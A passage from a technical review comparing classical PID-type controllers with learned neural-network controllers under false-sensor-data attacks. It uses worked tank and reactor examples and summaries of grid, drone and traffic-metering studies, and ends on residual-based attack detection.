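How far a false reading can push a PI controller depends on the tuning. The controller used so far has Kp = 4 and Tᵢ = 10 seconds, giving an integral gain Ki = Kp/Tᵢ of 0.4. Its integral time equals the tank's time constant, so the loop approaches its target without overshooting, and the peak-to-peak gain is exactly 1.

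Now raise Ki to 1, which corresponds to Tᵢ = 4 seconds. The response becomes

h(s) = 0.4 e^(−s/4) cos(0.194 s)

The loop's impulse response is positive for the first 8 seconds and then changes sign. A constant bias b pushes the water to 1.10b below the setpoint before it settles at b below it. A bias that varies in step with the loop's oscillation can push the water slightly further. Adding the sizes of the positive and negative areas under the impulse response gives a peak-to-peak gain of 1.21.

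With no draught and ignoring the heater's limits, P control therefore keeps the water between 6 and 14 degrees for any bias of up to 5 degrees. The slower PI controller does the same for a bias of up to 4 degrees, and the faster one for up to 3.3 degrees.

The gain does not cover frozen or replayed readings, since no fixed B limits them.

### An unstable plant reverses the comparison

On the tank, weak feedback limits the damage, and with no feedback at all a false reading does nothing. The chemical reactor from the discussion of predictions behaves differently. It amplifies its own deviations, according to

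τ x′ = x + K u

with x and u measured from their steady values. It needs feedback with K Kp greater than 1 just to stay where it is. Under P control, a constant bias shifts it by

−K Kp b / (K Kp − 1)

The minus sign in the denominator makes the shift larger than the bias. With K = 1, the shift is −1.33b at Kp = 4 and −5b at Kp = 1.25, a gain that barely stabilizes the reactor.

For example, if Kp = 4 and the thermometer reads 2 degrees too high, the controller cools the reactor. When the true temperature is 2 degrees below the setpoint, the thermometer reads the setpoint and the controller stops cooling, but a reactor that is too cool keeps cooling by itself. The temperature settles at 2.67 degrees below the setpoint, where the thermometer reads 0.67 degrees below it and the controller supplies the 2.67 units of heating needed to prevent further cooling.

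| Loop | Final shift from a constant bias b | Peak-to-peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tank, P, Kp = 4 | −0.8b | 0.8 |
| Tank, PI, Kp = 4, Ki = 0.4 | −b | 1.0 |
| Tank, PI, Kp = 4, Ki = 1 | −b | 1.21 |
| Reactor, P, Kp = 4 | −1.33b | 1.33 |
| Reactor, P, Kp = 1.25 | −5b | 5 |
| Reactor, PI, Kp = 4, Ki = 0.4 | −b | 1.74 |

Integral action helps the reactor against a constant bias by bringing the final shift back to −b. However, the deviation reaches 1.36b before it settles, and a varying bias can push it to 1.74 times the bound on the bias. A designer who knows only the size of the attack would still prefer the P controller with the higher gain.

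No controller that relies only on the false sensor can keep the gain below 1 on the reactor. If the reactor drifts slightly off its setpoint, false data can keep the reading at the setpoint until the deviation grows to B. Until then, neither a P formula nor a network with a long memory has any data that would prompt a correction. The tank has no such minimum gain, because a heater fixed at 10 units keeps it safe without a sensor. *On the Computation of Worst Attacks* (2017) also traces the most destructive attacks on linear systems to properties of the plant, including this kind of instability.

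Actuator limits protected the tank, but they make the reactor more vulnerable. If the reactor's controller can add or remove at most 10 units of heat, it cannot recover from a deviation of more than 10 degrees. Under P control with Kp = 4, any lasting bias above 7.5 degrees pushes the reactor past that point. *Controller Design* calls the combination of actuator limits and an unstable plant particularly serious for this reason, though it adds that the combination is uncommon in process control.

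### A learned controller with one input

A neural network has no Kp, but it has a local slope, the amount by which its command changes when the reading changes slightly. Let k be the number of heater units by which the network lowers its command for each extra degree in the reading. Near the setpoint, a learned controller for the tank then behaves like a P controller with gain k, and a small bias shifts the water by

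−k b / (1 + k)

If the network has learned a slope of 4, this is −0.8b again. Being a network makes it no more fragile.

The result also holds for large biases, provided the network has no memory, uses the one thermometer, and never raises its command when the reading rises. The slope of its curve may vary, so k now stands for the average slope between the reading at the setpoint and the reading at which the loop settles. Since k/(1 + k) is always less than 1, the water temperature moves in the direction opposite to the bias and by less than b. The bias therefore shifts the temperature less under any such network than under a PI controller.

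An engineer can check the condition by feeding the network every plausible reading and plotting the commands. The network needs further analysis if it stores past readings or outputs changes to the command instead of the command itself, because it may then accumulate errors as an integral term does.

Training does little to constrain a network's output at readings that are rare in the training data, so its slope may have the wrong sign over some range, where a higher reading makes it heat more. If the command rises by 0.5 units per degree, k is −0.5 and the shift is +b. At 0.8 units per degree, the shift is +4b, five times the P controller's and in the direction of the false reading. Above 1 unit per degree, the temperature runs away until the network's slope changes or the heater reaches a limit. The P formula cannot have such a range because its slope is the same everywhere.

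### Extra inputs are extra entry points

Most learned controllers use more than one reading, which affects the calculation more than the shape of the curve does. Suppose the tank's network also reads a thermometer in the air duct. The network's slope for the water temperature is still 4, but it adds 10 units of heat for every degree the air cools. When the readings are true, the network can respond to a cold draught before the water cools.

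If the air thermometer reads b degrees too low, the network adds 10b units of heat that the water does not need. Feedback from the water thermometer removes four fifths of the effect, leaving the water 2b degrees too warm. A 2-degree error on the air thermometer therefore takes the water to its upper limit of 14 degrees, while the same error on the water thermometer would move it by 1.6 degrees. An attacker who controls both thermometers can shift the water temperature by 2.8b degrees. In general, the largest possible shift is the sum of each input's slope times its largest bias, divided by 1 + k, where k is the slope for the water temperature.

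A drone experiment suggests that extra inputs are often the reason for choosing a learned controller. Liu and Huang (2025), in *Rich State Observations Empower Reinforcement Learning to Surpass PID*, simulated a drone that lifts one end of a beam by a rope to roll a ball to a chosen spot and keep it there. The learned controller received eight inputs: the ball's position error, the latest change in that error, the change in that change, the ball's speed, the beam's angle and rate of rotation, the drone's vertical speed, and the controller's own last command. The PID controller used only the first three.

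The learned controller brought the ball to within a centimetre of its target in all 1,000 test runs. The PID controller did the same only when the researchers limited the drone's vertical speed to 0.1 metres per second. When the limit was 0.5 metres per second, it succeeded in 14 percent of runs.

Liu and Huang considered three explanations for the gap. Training might have found better gains than manual tuning, a network might suit a nonlinear plant better than a linear formula, or the additional inputs might have caused the gap. They retrained the network with only the three PID inputs.

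| Limit on the drone's vertical speed | PID, three inputs | Learned, three inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 100% success | 90% success |
| 0.3 m/s | 61% success | 36% success |
| 0.5 m/s | 14% success | 7% success |

The network had a lower success rate than the classical controller at every speed limit when both received the same three inputs. The researchers concluded that the network's advantage came from its richer observations. The evidence is fairly strong for this task, but a different training method might have produced a better network with three inputs. The researchers also did not test a classical controller with all eight inputs, so the experiment does not show whether the task needed a network or only more sensors.

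Liu and Huang take their finding as a reason to install more sensors. They did not test any attack, but the tank calculation shows the drawback of adding sensors. All three PID inputs come from one measurement, the ball's position. The learned controller's other inputs include the beam's angle and the drone's speed, which would normally need their own sensors. Each extra sensor is another place to insert false data, with its own slope. Removing the extra inputs would return the controller to the performance of the three-input version.

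Adding inputs does not always make a controller more vulnerable to false readings. A controller can check several sensors against one another, for example by taking the median of three thermometers, so that no single false reading changes its output much. But ordinary training on true data rewards a network for using whatever improves control, whether or not it cross-checks its sensors, so its output may become very sensitive to a poorly protected sensor.

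Checking also becomes harder with more inputs. Sweeping one input over 100 values takes 100 calculations, while covering every combination of eight inputs at the same resolution takes 100⁸, or 10¹⁶.

### Lipschitz bounds

When engineers cannot try every combination, they can look for a single number that limits the slope everywhere. A Lipschitz constant L for the policy π guarantees that

|π(y₁) − π(y₂)| ≤ L |y₁ − y₂|

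for every pair of readings. A bias of up to B can then change the command by at most L × B. For the tank's P controller, L is 4, so a 2-degree bias changes the command by at most 8 units.

This limits the first reaction of the heater, but the quantity of interest is where the water ends up. L records the size of a slope and not its sign. Someone who knows only L has to allow for a controller that heats more when the reading rises, and the best available guarantee for the tank is a shift of at most

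L B / (1 − L)

which holds only if L is below 1. With L = 4 there is no guarantee at all, although the P controller's true shift is 0.8B. If the designer also knows that the command never rises with the reading, the shift is always less than B, whatever L may be. A network built so that its output can only fall as the temperature reading rises therefore offers a better guarantee than a small Lipschitz constant, at least on a stable plant with one sensor.

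The values of L that engineers calculate for networks also tend to be too large. Computing the exact constant of a large network is usually impractical, so a common method multiplies together the greatest amplification of each layer. Suppose a tiny network's first layer makes two copies of the reading, each multiplied by 10, and its second layer adds −3 times one copy and 2.6 times the other. The slopes mostly cancel, so the command falls by only 4 units per degree. But the method multiplies the first layer's greatest amplification, 10, by the second's, 3 + 2.6 = 5.6, and gets 56, which is 14 times too high. In deeper networks, the overestimate can multiply from layer to layer.

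Finally, L covers every possible input, including combinations that the plant never produces, so one steep spot far from normal operation raises the constant for the whole network. Covering these inputs is somewhat useful during an attack, because false readings can feed the network such inputs, but a large L doesn't prove that the network is dangerous. Penalizing sharp changes during training, as Zhang and colleagues did, reduces the real slopes and usually the calculated bound too.

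### Evidence that both kinds of controller can be exploited

Research on power systems shows weaknesses in both kinds of controller. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) describes attacks on a learned controller that charged and discharged a building's battery to reduce demand on the grid. The controller received 31 inputs, including weather forecasts and electricity prices. Small, coordinated changes to these inputs made the building draw considerably more electricity, and some of the changes were hard to distinguish statistically from ordinary data.

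The same study shows that a controller's steepest slope can be a misleading measure of its vulnerability to false data. Attacks had only about a quarter as much effect on a version that chose from a fixed list of battery settings as on a version with continuous settings. A controller that jumps between fixed settings has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its command changes abruptly at certain inputs. But false data leave the command unchanged unless they move the input across one of those jumps. Training against attacks reduced their effect further.

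*Adversarial Robustness of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Secondary Control*, by Shereen, Kazari and Dán, found that learned voltage controllers were less exposed to false readings than conventional ones in a simulated microgrid with four generators. The study increased the largest false voltage the attacker could report and recorded the largest resulting deviation. The relationship was roughly a straight line, as it would be in a linear loop. Each additional volt of false data added more than a volt of deviation for the conventional controllers, which the paper describes as model predictive, but not always for the learned ones.

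The formulas above plausibly explain this result, though the researchers did not test the explanation. The conventional controllers use the current error to calculate how fast to change their voltage setting, so they accumulate errors as an integral term does, and integral action gives a gain of at least 1. The learned controllers set the voltage directly from the present and previous readings. They were not compared with a plain P controller, so the result does not show whether a proportional fallback would have done better or worse.

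Conventional controllers can be exploited even when all their readings are true. Many solar and wind installations use volt-var control, a fixed rule that adjusts an inverter's reactive power whenever the voltage is off target. Reactive power is the part of the inverter's output that supports the grid's voltage. *Learning to Attack Powergrids with DERs* (Veith, Wenninghoff and colleagues, 2022) showed that, in a simulated grid, an attacker who controlled several installations could cause real voltage swings that the other inverters then made worse. The rule studied in the paper adds each correction to the previous setting, so it too accumulates errors, and it can overshoot. A learning program found this weakness without any information about how the grid or the rule worked.

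The simulation favoured the attacker because the installations were unusually large for the grid and, as Veith and colleagues acknowledge, a real operator would have disconnected the offending ones after the first swing. They still conclude that a fixed rule is at a disadvantage against an opponent who can keep searching for its weaknesses, and they recommend controllers that keep adapting. This conclusion is a reason not to leave a classical fallback in charge for long, but it does not directly apply to false sensor data, because no reading in their experiment was false.

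## What direct comparisons under attack have found

Short formulas can describe a tank, but engineers mostly want learned controllers for far more complicated plants. For those plants, the evidence has to come from tests that feed the same false data to a learned controller and a classical one. In the few such tests that researchers have run, the learned controller usually did better, but it often had an advantage that the classical one lacked.

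### Performance without an attack

Switching to a fallback gives up whatever the learned controller adds in normal operation. Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2026), in *Deep reinforcement learning in applied control*, measured that difference on four plants. They trained networks with DDPG, PPO, TD3 (a refinement of DDPG that uses two critics) and TD-MPC2 (which learns a model of the plant and plans ahead with it).

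The classical controller was a linear quadratic regulator with integral action (LQI), which multiplies each of the plant's measured states and the accumulated error by a fixed gain. The gains come from a standard calculation that minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors and squared commands. The networks received the same states, and their reward was the negative of that sum.

The table shows the total squared error for each test, so lower is better. The gain margin is how much stronger the controller's response could become before the loop became unstable.

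| Plant | Squared error, LQI | Squared error, networks | Gain margin, LQI | Gain margin, networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactor | 2.0 | 1.0 to 1.2 | 40 dB | 1.8 to 2.5 dB |
| Two masses joined by a spring | 6.0 | 7.1 to 8.6 | 21 dB | 1.4 to 2.9 dB |
| Steering of an underwater vehicle | 15.2 | 1.7 to 7.4 | 25 dB | 13 to 16 dB |
| Altitude of a small quadrotor (real hardware) | 1.6 | 1.8 to 2.3 | Not reported | Not reported |

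The networks had smaller errors than the LQI controller on two plants and larger errors on the other two. Agyei and colleagues used the same LQI weights for every plant and acknowledge that these may not suit each one, which could explain part of the gap on the underwater vehicle. The weights probably don't explain the whole gap, because the PPO network had less than half the LQI controller's error with almost the same peak command. They conclude that learned controllers do not greatly outperform simple feedback with integral action on ordinary regulation tasks.

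The study included no attack, but its gain margins matter for security because an attacker who exaggerated every deviation in the sensor readings by 40 percent would have the same effect as raising the controller's gain by 40 percent. With a margin of 40 dB, the controller's response could become 100 times stronger before the system became unstable, while a margin of 2 dB allows an increase of only 26 percent. By these figures, the 40 percent attack would destabilize every network on the first two plants but neither of the LQI controllers. The calculation is only approximate for a network, because its response varies from state to state.

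In one test the classical controller failed. Agyei and colleagues gave the underwater vehicle a larger change of course, limited its rudder's angle and speed, and added fast dynamics that the design model had left out. The LQI controller went into growing oscillations, which they attribute to integral windup. All four networks stayed stable, although two overshot the target by about half. The LQI controller had no protection against windup, so the test is weak evidence about classical controllers that have it.

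The researchers left out PID control because it does not optimize over all of a plant's states.

A benchmark of nine simulated industrial systems gave similarly mixed results in 2022. In 100 runs with random inputs, the conventional controllers kept to hard safety limits about as well as the learned ones or better on seven systems. On the other two, a water tank and a steam condenser, PID control overshot the limits. The researchers then searched for outside conditions that would make each controller break its limits, but they did not falsify sensor data. On the water tank, every search made the PID controller fail, and none made either of the two learned ones fail. On a rocket-landing task, the learned controller failed in the first simulation of every search, while the conventional one failed in only 9 to 20 of 30 searches, depending on the search method.

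The same benchmark included hybrids of the two kinds of controller. A hybrid that chose between them based on the plant's state mostly did better than one that averaged their commands or switched between them at random.

### Learned tuning under drift, noise and frozen readings

Garcés, Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied controllers under three kinds of attack: a growing bias, added noise, and denial of service that freezes the reading. Their plant follows the equation

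x(k+1) = (1 − Tₛ/τ) x(k) + (Tₛ K/τ) u(k)

where Tₛ is the time between samples. This is the heated tank in discrete steps, except that τ varies. Even without an attack, the readings contained noise, delays, lost messages and a slow drift.

The network in this study tunes a classical controller rather than replacing it. In one version, it adjusts the three gains of a PID controller at every step, within fixed bounds. In the other, it sets how heavily model predictive control (MPC) penalizes errors and how heavily it penalizes changes in the command. MPC uses a model to calculate the best series of commands over the next few steps, applies the first one and then recalculates.

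Garcés and colleagues trained both versions with PPO and DDPG and tried four reward formulas. The most resilient controllers came from a formula that rewards each decrease in

V = e² + λ I²

where I is the accumulated error and λ is a positive weight. The network-tuned MPC was more resilient than the network-tuned PID controller, which responded more sharply around the attacks but took much less time to train. Both had smaller average errors than an adaptive controller and a Koopman controller, which relies on a linear model fitted to data.

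It is unclear how much the learned tuning improves on a PID controller with fixed gains. Garcés and colleagues list fixed PID among their benchmarks but do not discuss its results or give its gains. They present most of their results as radar charts, without tables of values.

Under PI control, a constant sensor bias b moves the tank's temperature by −b whatever the gains are, so tuning cannot correct it. The network might be able to detect the bias from its other inputs, which include the last command. If the thermometer reads 2 degrees too high, the heater runs at 8 units while the reading stays at 10. But a warm spell worth two units of heating would produce the same command and reading.

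The network also received the time elapsed since the start of the simulated episode, which could inflate the results. Because the slow drift began at a prescribed step, the network could learn when to change the gains from the elapsed time alone, without learning anything from the readings. A real attack would not follow that schedule.

One of the resilience scores, called adaptive capacity, also has an odd property. The formula is

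AdC = 1 − (mean squared error after recovery) / (mean squared error before the attack)

with negative results set to zero. Suppose one controller has a mean squared error of 0.01 before the attack and returns to exactly 0.01 afterwards. It scores 0. Another starts at 1.0 and ends at 0.25, so it scores 0.75 although its error is 25 times larger. Garcés and colleagues interpret a score near 0 as a failure to restore normal performance, and scores between 0 and 1 as partial recovery with an error still above its earlier level. By their formula, any score above 0 means that the error has fallen below that level. If the charts follow the formula as printed, they favour controllers that did badly before the attack.

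The error is also ambiguous, because the paper uses y for both the plant's output and the measured value. A score based on the measured value would not show the harm that a constant bias causes under PI control.

### Grid frequency under false data

The clearest reported win for a learned controller over PID control comes from power grids. A grid's frequency falls when consumers draw more power than the generators supply, and rises when they draw less. Automatic generation control adjusts the generators to correct the imbalance. Operators divide a large grid into areas joined by tie-lines, and the controller in each area acts on its area control error:

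ACE = ΔP + β Δf

Here Δf is the frequency's deviation from its nominal value, ΔP is the deviation from schedule of the power leaving through the tie-lines, and β is a constant.

Dimitropoulos, Syrmakesis and Hatziargyriou (2024), in *DRL2FC*, trained a deep Q-network to control a simulated two-area grid, using training simulations that included attacks. They compared the network with PID control, a linear quadratic regulator and MPC, all of which they describe as fine-tuned. After ordinary load changes, the network performed about as well as the others. With false data, the conventional controllers left a lasting frequency deviation, while the network brought the frequency back to its nominal value.

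The paper is two pages long, plots only one of its three tests, and reports no numerical errors, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. In each test, the attacker left several signals untouched.

| Test | What the attacker altered | What stayed true |
|---|---|---|
| Load step in area 1, then a constant false frequency offset | Frequency reading in area 2 | Frequency reading in area 1, both tie-line readings |
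| Coordinated false pulses | Tie-line readings in both areas | Both frequency readings |
| Load change with a steadily growing false signal | Command in area 1 | All sensor readings |

A short calculation explains the conventional controllers' failure in the first test. Once the grid has settled, both areas have the same frequency, and the power leaving one area enters the other. Suppose that both have the same β, and that the attacker adds b to the frequency reading in area 2. Controllers with integral action bring both area control errors to zero:

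ΔP + β Δf = 0

−ΔP + β (Δf + b) = 0

Adding these equations gives Δf = −b/2. The frequency is therefore off by half the false amount, b, and fine-tuning the gains could not have changed that.

A small change to the classical rule would have returned both frequency and tie-line flow to normal. If area 2 ignores its frequency reading and controls only its tie-line flow, the second equation becomes −ΔP = 0, and the first then gives Δf = 0. A fixed formula can therefore use the true readings to do what the network did, provided that something identifies the false sensor.

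Tie-line flow keeps changing for as long as the two areas have different frequencies. If the flow is steady but the sensors report a lasting difference in frequency, at least one of them is wrong, but the readings do not show which. A network trained only on attacks on area 2 would not need to identify the false sensor, because ignoring area 2's sensor would already have earned it more reward during training. Dimitropoulos and colleagues do not specify which sensors their training attacks altered or analyse which inputs the network relied on.

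In the third test, the attacker changed a command rather than sensor data. This attack is also harder for integral action to correct than a constant false command. If an attacker's addition to the tank's heater command grew by 0.1 units per second, the PI controller with an integral gain of 0.4 would leave a constant error of 0.25 degrees. A controller that fails to hold the deviation at exactly zero could therefore have an error that small.

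### Retraining for load-frequency control

In *Securing Cyber-Physical LFC Systems*, Dini, Sheshyekani and Dagdougui studied the same task on a larger simulated grid with three areas and nine generators. They gave each area its own network, trained with a multi-agent version of DDPG. Each network received the frequency, tie-line and mechanical power deviations, the accumulated area control error, and its rate of change.

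The researchers first attacked area 1 by adding random noise to the frequency and tie-line inputs. This badly disturbed area 1 and, through the tie-lines, the other two areas. The disturbance lasted several seconds after the attack ended, which the researchers attribute to the accumulated error, one of the network's inputs. A network can therefore recover slowly, like a PI controller, even if it has no explicit integral term.

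They then retrained the networks for 100 episodes with small changes to the inputs, using the critic to find the direction of change that most reduced the expected reward. After retraining, the grid's frequency stayed acceptable when noise disturbed all three areas at once.

This test was mild in two ways. First, random noise mostly averages out. Suppose the error in the tank's temperature reading has a standard deviation of 2 degrees and changes at random every 0.1 seconds. Ignoring the heater's limits, the water temperature under P control then varies with a standard deviation of only about 0.25 degrees, whereas a constant bias of 2 degrees shifts it by 1.6 degrees.

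Second, the noise affected only two of the five inputs. In a real control centre, a false frequency or tie-line reading would also distort the area control error calculated from it, and therefore two more inputs. Those inputs stayed accurate in the simulation, so the retrained network may have learned to rely on them.

Dini and colleagues did not include a PID controller, so their results show an improvement over the original network but not whether switching to a classical controller would help. Vu and Doan (2026) make a similar comparison in *Fixed-Time Resilient Integral Reinforcement Learning for Input-Constrained Unknown Nonlinear Systems*. They prove that their learned controller brings a plant close to its target within a fixed time despite false data. In an example with a two-link robot, the controller performed better when its critic started from informed values.

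### Ramp metering: an attacked network and an unattacked rule

A ramp meter is a traffic signal that limits how quickly cars join a motorway. Liu, Liu and Han (2023), in *Analyzing Robustness of the Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in Ramp Metering Applications*, compared a deep Q-network with ALINEA, a widely used fixed rule:

R(k) = R(k−1) + K_R [ô − o(k−1)]

R is the number of cars per hour that the signal admits, o is the share of time that vehicles cover a detector downstream of the ramp, and ô is the desired value of o. Each cycle, ALINEA adds a correction to the previous rate, so it accumulates errors like an integral controller. If an attacker added a constant amount to the detector reading, ALINEA would hold the true occupancy below ô by that amount, as long as the rate stayed between its limits of 400 and 1,600 cars per hour.

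The network took 16 inputs, which were the traffic volume and occupancy from four groups of detectors over each of the last two 30-second intervals. Liu and colleagues separated training from testing more clearly than most studies do. They trained the network on a simulated road with three ramps and varied traffic, then tested it on a model of five ramps along Interstate 24 in Tennessee.

The attacks used the network's own gradients to find small changes to its inputs. One made the network admit as many cars as possible, and the other made it admit as few as possible.

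| Controller | Total travel time, vehicle-hours | Compared with ALINEA |
|---|---|---|
| No ramp metering | 4,433 | 7.2% more |
| ALINEA, true data | 4,134 | – |
| Network, true data | 3,498 | 15.4% less |
| Network, first attack | 4,006 | 3.1% less |
| Network, second attack | 4,056 | 1.9% less |

The attacks removed 80 and 88 percent of the network's advantage over ALINEA, but Liu and colleagues emphasize that the attacked network still did better. ALINEA had true data throughout, so the comparison covers a case that favours switching, in which the fallback uses a detector that the attacker has not reached. Even then, switching would have increased travel time by 2 or 3 percent.

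The result depends on the size of the attack, which the paper does not report. A slightly stronger attack could have made the network worse than ALINEA, and a difference of 2 percent under a single pattern of traffic may be due to chance. The total also does not show large local differences, such as at the first ramp, where travel time was 69 percent longer under the unattacked network than with no metering.

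ALINEA was also not necessarily the strongest classical rule available. Liu and colleagues mention a version with both proportional and integral action, and a scheme that coordinates several ramps, but they did not test either.

### Were the comparisons fair?

The next table lists the conditions of the four studies that included an attack. None of these studies reports how many times the researchers repeated the training.

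| Study | Attacks during training | Classical controller in the comparison | Who the attack was aimed at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcés and colleagues | Not specified | Fixed PID listed, results not discussed | The same attack on all controllers |
| Dimitropoulos and colleagues | Yes, details not given | Fine-tuned PID, no detector mentioned | The same attack on all controllers |
| Dini and colleagues | Yes, stronger than in the test | None | No one in particular: random noise |
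| Liu and colleagues | No | ALINEA, with true data | The network only |

A controller can perform much better in a test if it was trained on the attacks used there. The drone controller ARMOR, for example, succeeded less often against types of attack that were not in its training. A PID controller tuned for load changes and then tested on false data has a similar disadvantage, because its designer had no chance to tune it for the attack.

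That chance could change the outcome, since a designer who expects large biases can limit the damage on the tank by lowering the P controller's gain. Engineers do design fixed formulas with attacks in mind. Aryan, Raja and colleagues propose a three-parameter controller for grids that must keep running while an attack goes undetected, in *A Resilient Tri-Parametric Fractional Frequency Control for Cybersecurity Threats Amid Latency*. A controller of that kind would be a better comparison for a network trained on attacks.

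Pairing a learned controller with a detector or estimator also makes the controller's own contribution hard to measure. In *Load frequency control based on reinforcement learning for microgrids*, the learned controller works with an observer, a program that estimates the true state of the plant, the false data and the disturbances. A PID controller could use the same estimates. Without a test of that combination, nobody can tell how much of the protection comes from the learned controller and how much from the observer.

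A difference in the sensors that controllers use can be enough to decide the result of a comparison. It was in the Minnesota traffic-signal study, where the fixed timetable used no sensor data, so attacks on that data could not affect it. A network with 16 inputs has more information than a rule with one, but an attacker also has more readings to alter.

Two networks trained with the same program can behave differently. Agyei and colleagues trained each network five times and mostly reported results for the best one. For the underwater vehicle, the best TD3 network settled in 2.8 seconds, while the average over all five was 3.5 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.8. An operator who trains a network only once should expect a result closer to the average. The LQI calculation gives the same gains every time.

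### Aiming the attack at each controller

An attack designed against one controller may barely affect another. In the earlier tank example, the learned controller reads both the water and air temperatures, so a false air reading can make it overheat the water. The same false reading has no effect on a P controller, which does not use the air thermometer. Testing only this attack would wrongly suggest that the P controller is immune to sensor-data attacks.

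An attacker who also controls the water thermometer can do more:

| Attack, up to 2 degrees on each thermometer | Shift under the network | Shift under the P controller |
|---|---|---|
| Air thermometer only | 4 degrees | 0 degrees |
| Both thermometers, the worst case for each controller | 5.6 degrees | 1.6 degrees |

The P controller still does better in this example, but it is no longer immune, and the order could change in another example. Using the same attack on every controller, as in the grid study, can favour whichever controller best withstands that attack.

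The worst attack on a simple rule is usually easy to find by pushing the one reading as far as possible in one direction. Finding the worst attack on a network takes a search, and a network that withstands a weak search may still fail under a better one. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran several attacks that used the network's weights, including some they developed themselves. A test with random noise alone, like the one on the three-area grid, can't rule out failure under a stronger attack.

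### What a fair test would involve

A fair comparison of the two controllers on their own could proceed as follows:

1. Give both controllers access to the same sensors, and specify which of them the attacker can alter and by how much.
2. Tell both designers about those limits, but keep at least one type of attack out of training and tuning.
3. Let the classical designer tune the gains against simulated attacks too, and give both controllers the same detector or estimator, if there is one.
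4. Search separately for the worst attack on each controller, with the same computing effort.
5. Train the network several times and report every run.
6. Measure the plant's true state, including the largest deviation and the time spent outside its limits, both with and without an attack.

A direct comparison would show which controller is better under attack, but a fallback has a harder task because it takes over partway through, from whatever state the attack has produced, and the attacker may then change targets. A test of the fallback has to start with the network controlling the system and continue through detection, the switch and recovery. Researchers would compare the combined system with the network alone and with the classical controller running from the start.

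The tank example shows why a comparison should cover the whole sequence and not only the final temperature. Suppose the attacker falsifies both thermometers by 2 degrees while the network is in control. The network commands more heat than the heater can supply, so the heater runs at its maximum of 20 units. The water starts at 10 degrees and passes its upper limit of 14 after 5.1 seconds. If the monitor switches to the P controller after 3 seconds, the water has reached only 12.6 degrees, and it then settles at 11.6 even though the water thermometer is still wrong. If the monitor takes 8 seconds to switch, the water settles at the same temperature but has already passed its limit.

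### The missing test of a proportional fallback

None of the comparisons above includes a plain P controller. The LQI controller and ALINEA both use integral action, which accumulates past errors, and the grid study used full PID control. Integral action makes a constant bias more harmful on a stable plant, so a P controller might have done better there than the classical controllers in these tests, though it might have done worse on an unstable plant.

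Researchers have tested parts of the full sequence. The microgrid study used a proportional fallback for a learned controller, but the fallback and the monitor received true data. The CyFence experiment ran from attack to recovery, but it used two PID controllers and a false setpoint instead of a false reading. PID-Piper covered the whole sequence under false sensor data, but the network was the backup.

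None of these studies has a P controller take over from a learned one while both rely on false data from the same sensor. The best available evidence for that case is the calculation for simple plants and the laboratory heater experiment by Umsonst and Sandberg.

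## Whether the attack can be noticed in time to switch

A fallback can limit the damage only after it takes over, because the learned controller keeps acting on the false data until then. A monitor can trigger the switch when the plant nears the edge of its safe set, as in the Simplex architecture, or when the sensor readings do not fit how the plant should behave.

### Safe-set checks on a false reading

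A safe-set check uses the reported state, so false data can make an unsafe plant look safe. Suppose the tank's water is at 6.5 degrees while the thermometer reads 10, and an attack makes the learned controller propose switching the heater off. The monitor starts from 10 and predicts that the water will be no colder than 8.9 degrees a second later, so it allows the command. In a 2-unit draught, the water actually cools to 5.7 degrees, below its limit of 6.

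*Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) shows the same failure in a simulated unicycle, a simple model of a wheeled vehicle. Two of its five sensors gave false data, so the data reaching the remote controller showed the vehicle behaving as intended while the real one broke its safety limit. The remedy was an onboard filter that received all five measurements. It estimated the vehicle's state from groups of three sensors, tested each estimate against the equations of motion, and corrected the commands only near the safety limit.

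A monitor without spare sensors can use a safety margin if the largest possible bias is known. For biases of up to 2 degrees, it would have to keep the predicted reading between about 8 and 12 degrees instead of 6 and 14. For biases of up to 4.5 degrees, no reading would be acceptable and the fallback would always be in control. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed margin with the exact set of states that could have produced the past measurements. Such work is recent, and *Secure Safety Filter* (2025), a paper on flight control, notes that only a few studies have examined the safety of the whole loop under sensor attack.

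When sensor data is accurate, a safe-set check can work well even if nobody has proved the monitor or the fallback correct. In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) searched for small displacements of the plant's real state, such as a bump that shifts a robot, that would make a learned controller fail. They trained a classifier to recognise the dangerous states and a second learned policy to take over in those states. Across 20 controllers for robots, vehicles and aircraft, this "shield" prevented between 82.6 and 100 percent of the failures and changed performance by 5.78 percent on average.

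Xiong's group then repeated the search against the shielded controllers and found no unsafe states for three of them. For a simulated humanoid robot, however, the shield reduced the number of unsafe states found by only 23 percent. The classifier always received the true state, so the study did not test it on false readings.

### Checking a reading against a model

A data check needs an expected value to compare with the reading. An observer can supply one. It is a program that simulates the plant from the controller's commands and keeps correcting the simulation toward the sensor reading. For the tank, the estimated temperature x̂ follows

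x̂′ = (−x̂ + u)/10 + 0.4 (y − x̂)

The first part is the tank's own equation. The second part moves the estimate toward the reading, and the observer gain of 0.4 per second sets how fast. The difference y − x̂ is the residual. It stays at zero when the reading is true, the model is exact and there is no draught. The simplest detector raises an alarm when the size of the residual exceeds a fixed threshold.

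The correction also pulls the estimate toward a false reading. Let g = x̂ − x be the error in the estimate. Under a constant bias b,

g′ = −0.1 g + 0.4 (b − g)

and g settles at 0.8b. The residual is b − g, so it settles at 0.2b. A detector with a threshold of 0.1 can therefore miss a lasting bias of 0.5 degrees, which lowers the water temperature by 0.4 degrees under P control. The bias has to build up gradually to escape notice. If it appeared all at once, the residual would start at 0.5 and set off the alarm before the estimate caught up.

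How far an undetected attack can push the plant depends on both the detector and the control loop. With a threshold of J, this detector limits an undetected bias to 5J. The P loop passes on 0.8 of that bias, so the water can move by at most 4J. The PI loop passes on all of it, so the limit is 5J. Both limits also hold for a bias that varies over time. Umsonst and Sandberg's attack on a laboratory heater also worked by staying below the alarm threshold.

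### What draughts do to the threshold

A threshold of 0.1 is too low for the tank, because a 2-unit draught makes the water colder than the simulation predicts and produces a residual of −0.4. To avoid an alarm in every such draught, the designer has to raise the threshold to 0.4.

A much larger attack can therefore go unnoticed. While the draught contributes −0.4 to the residual, a bias of up to 4 degrees can add +0.8 without raising an alarm.

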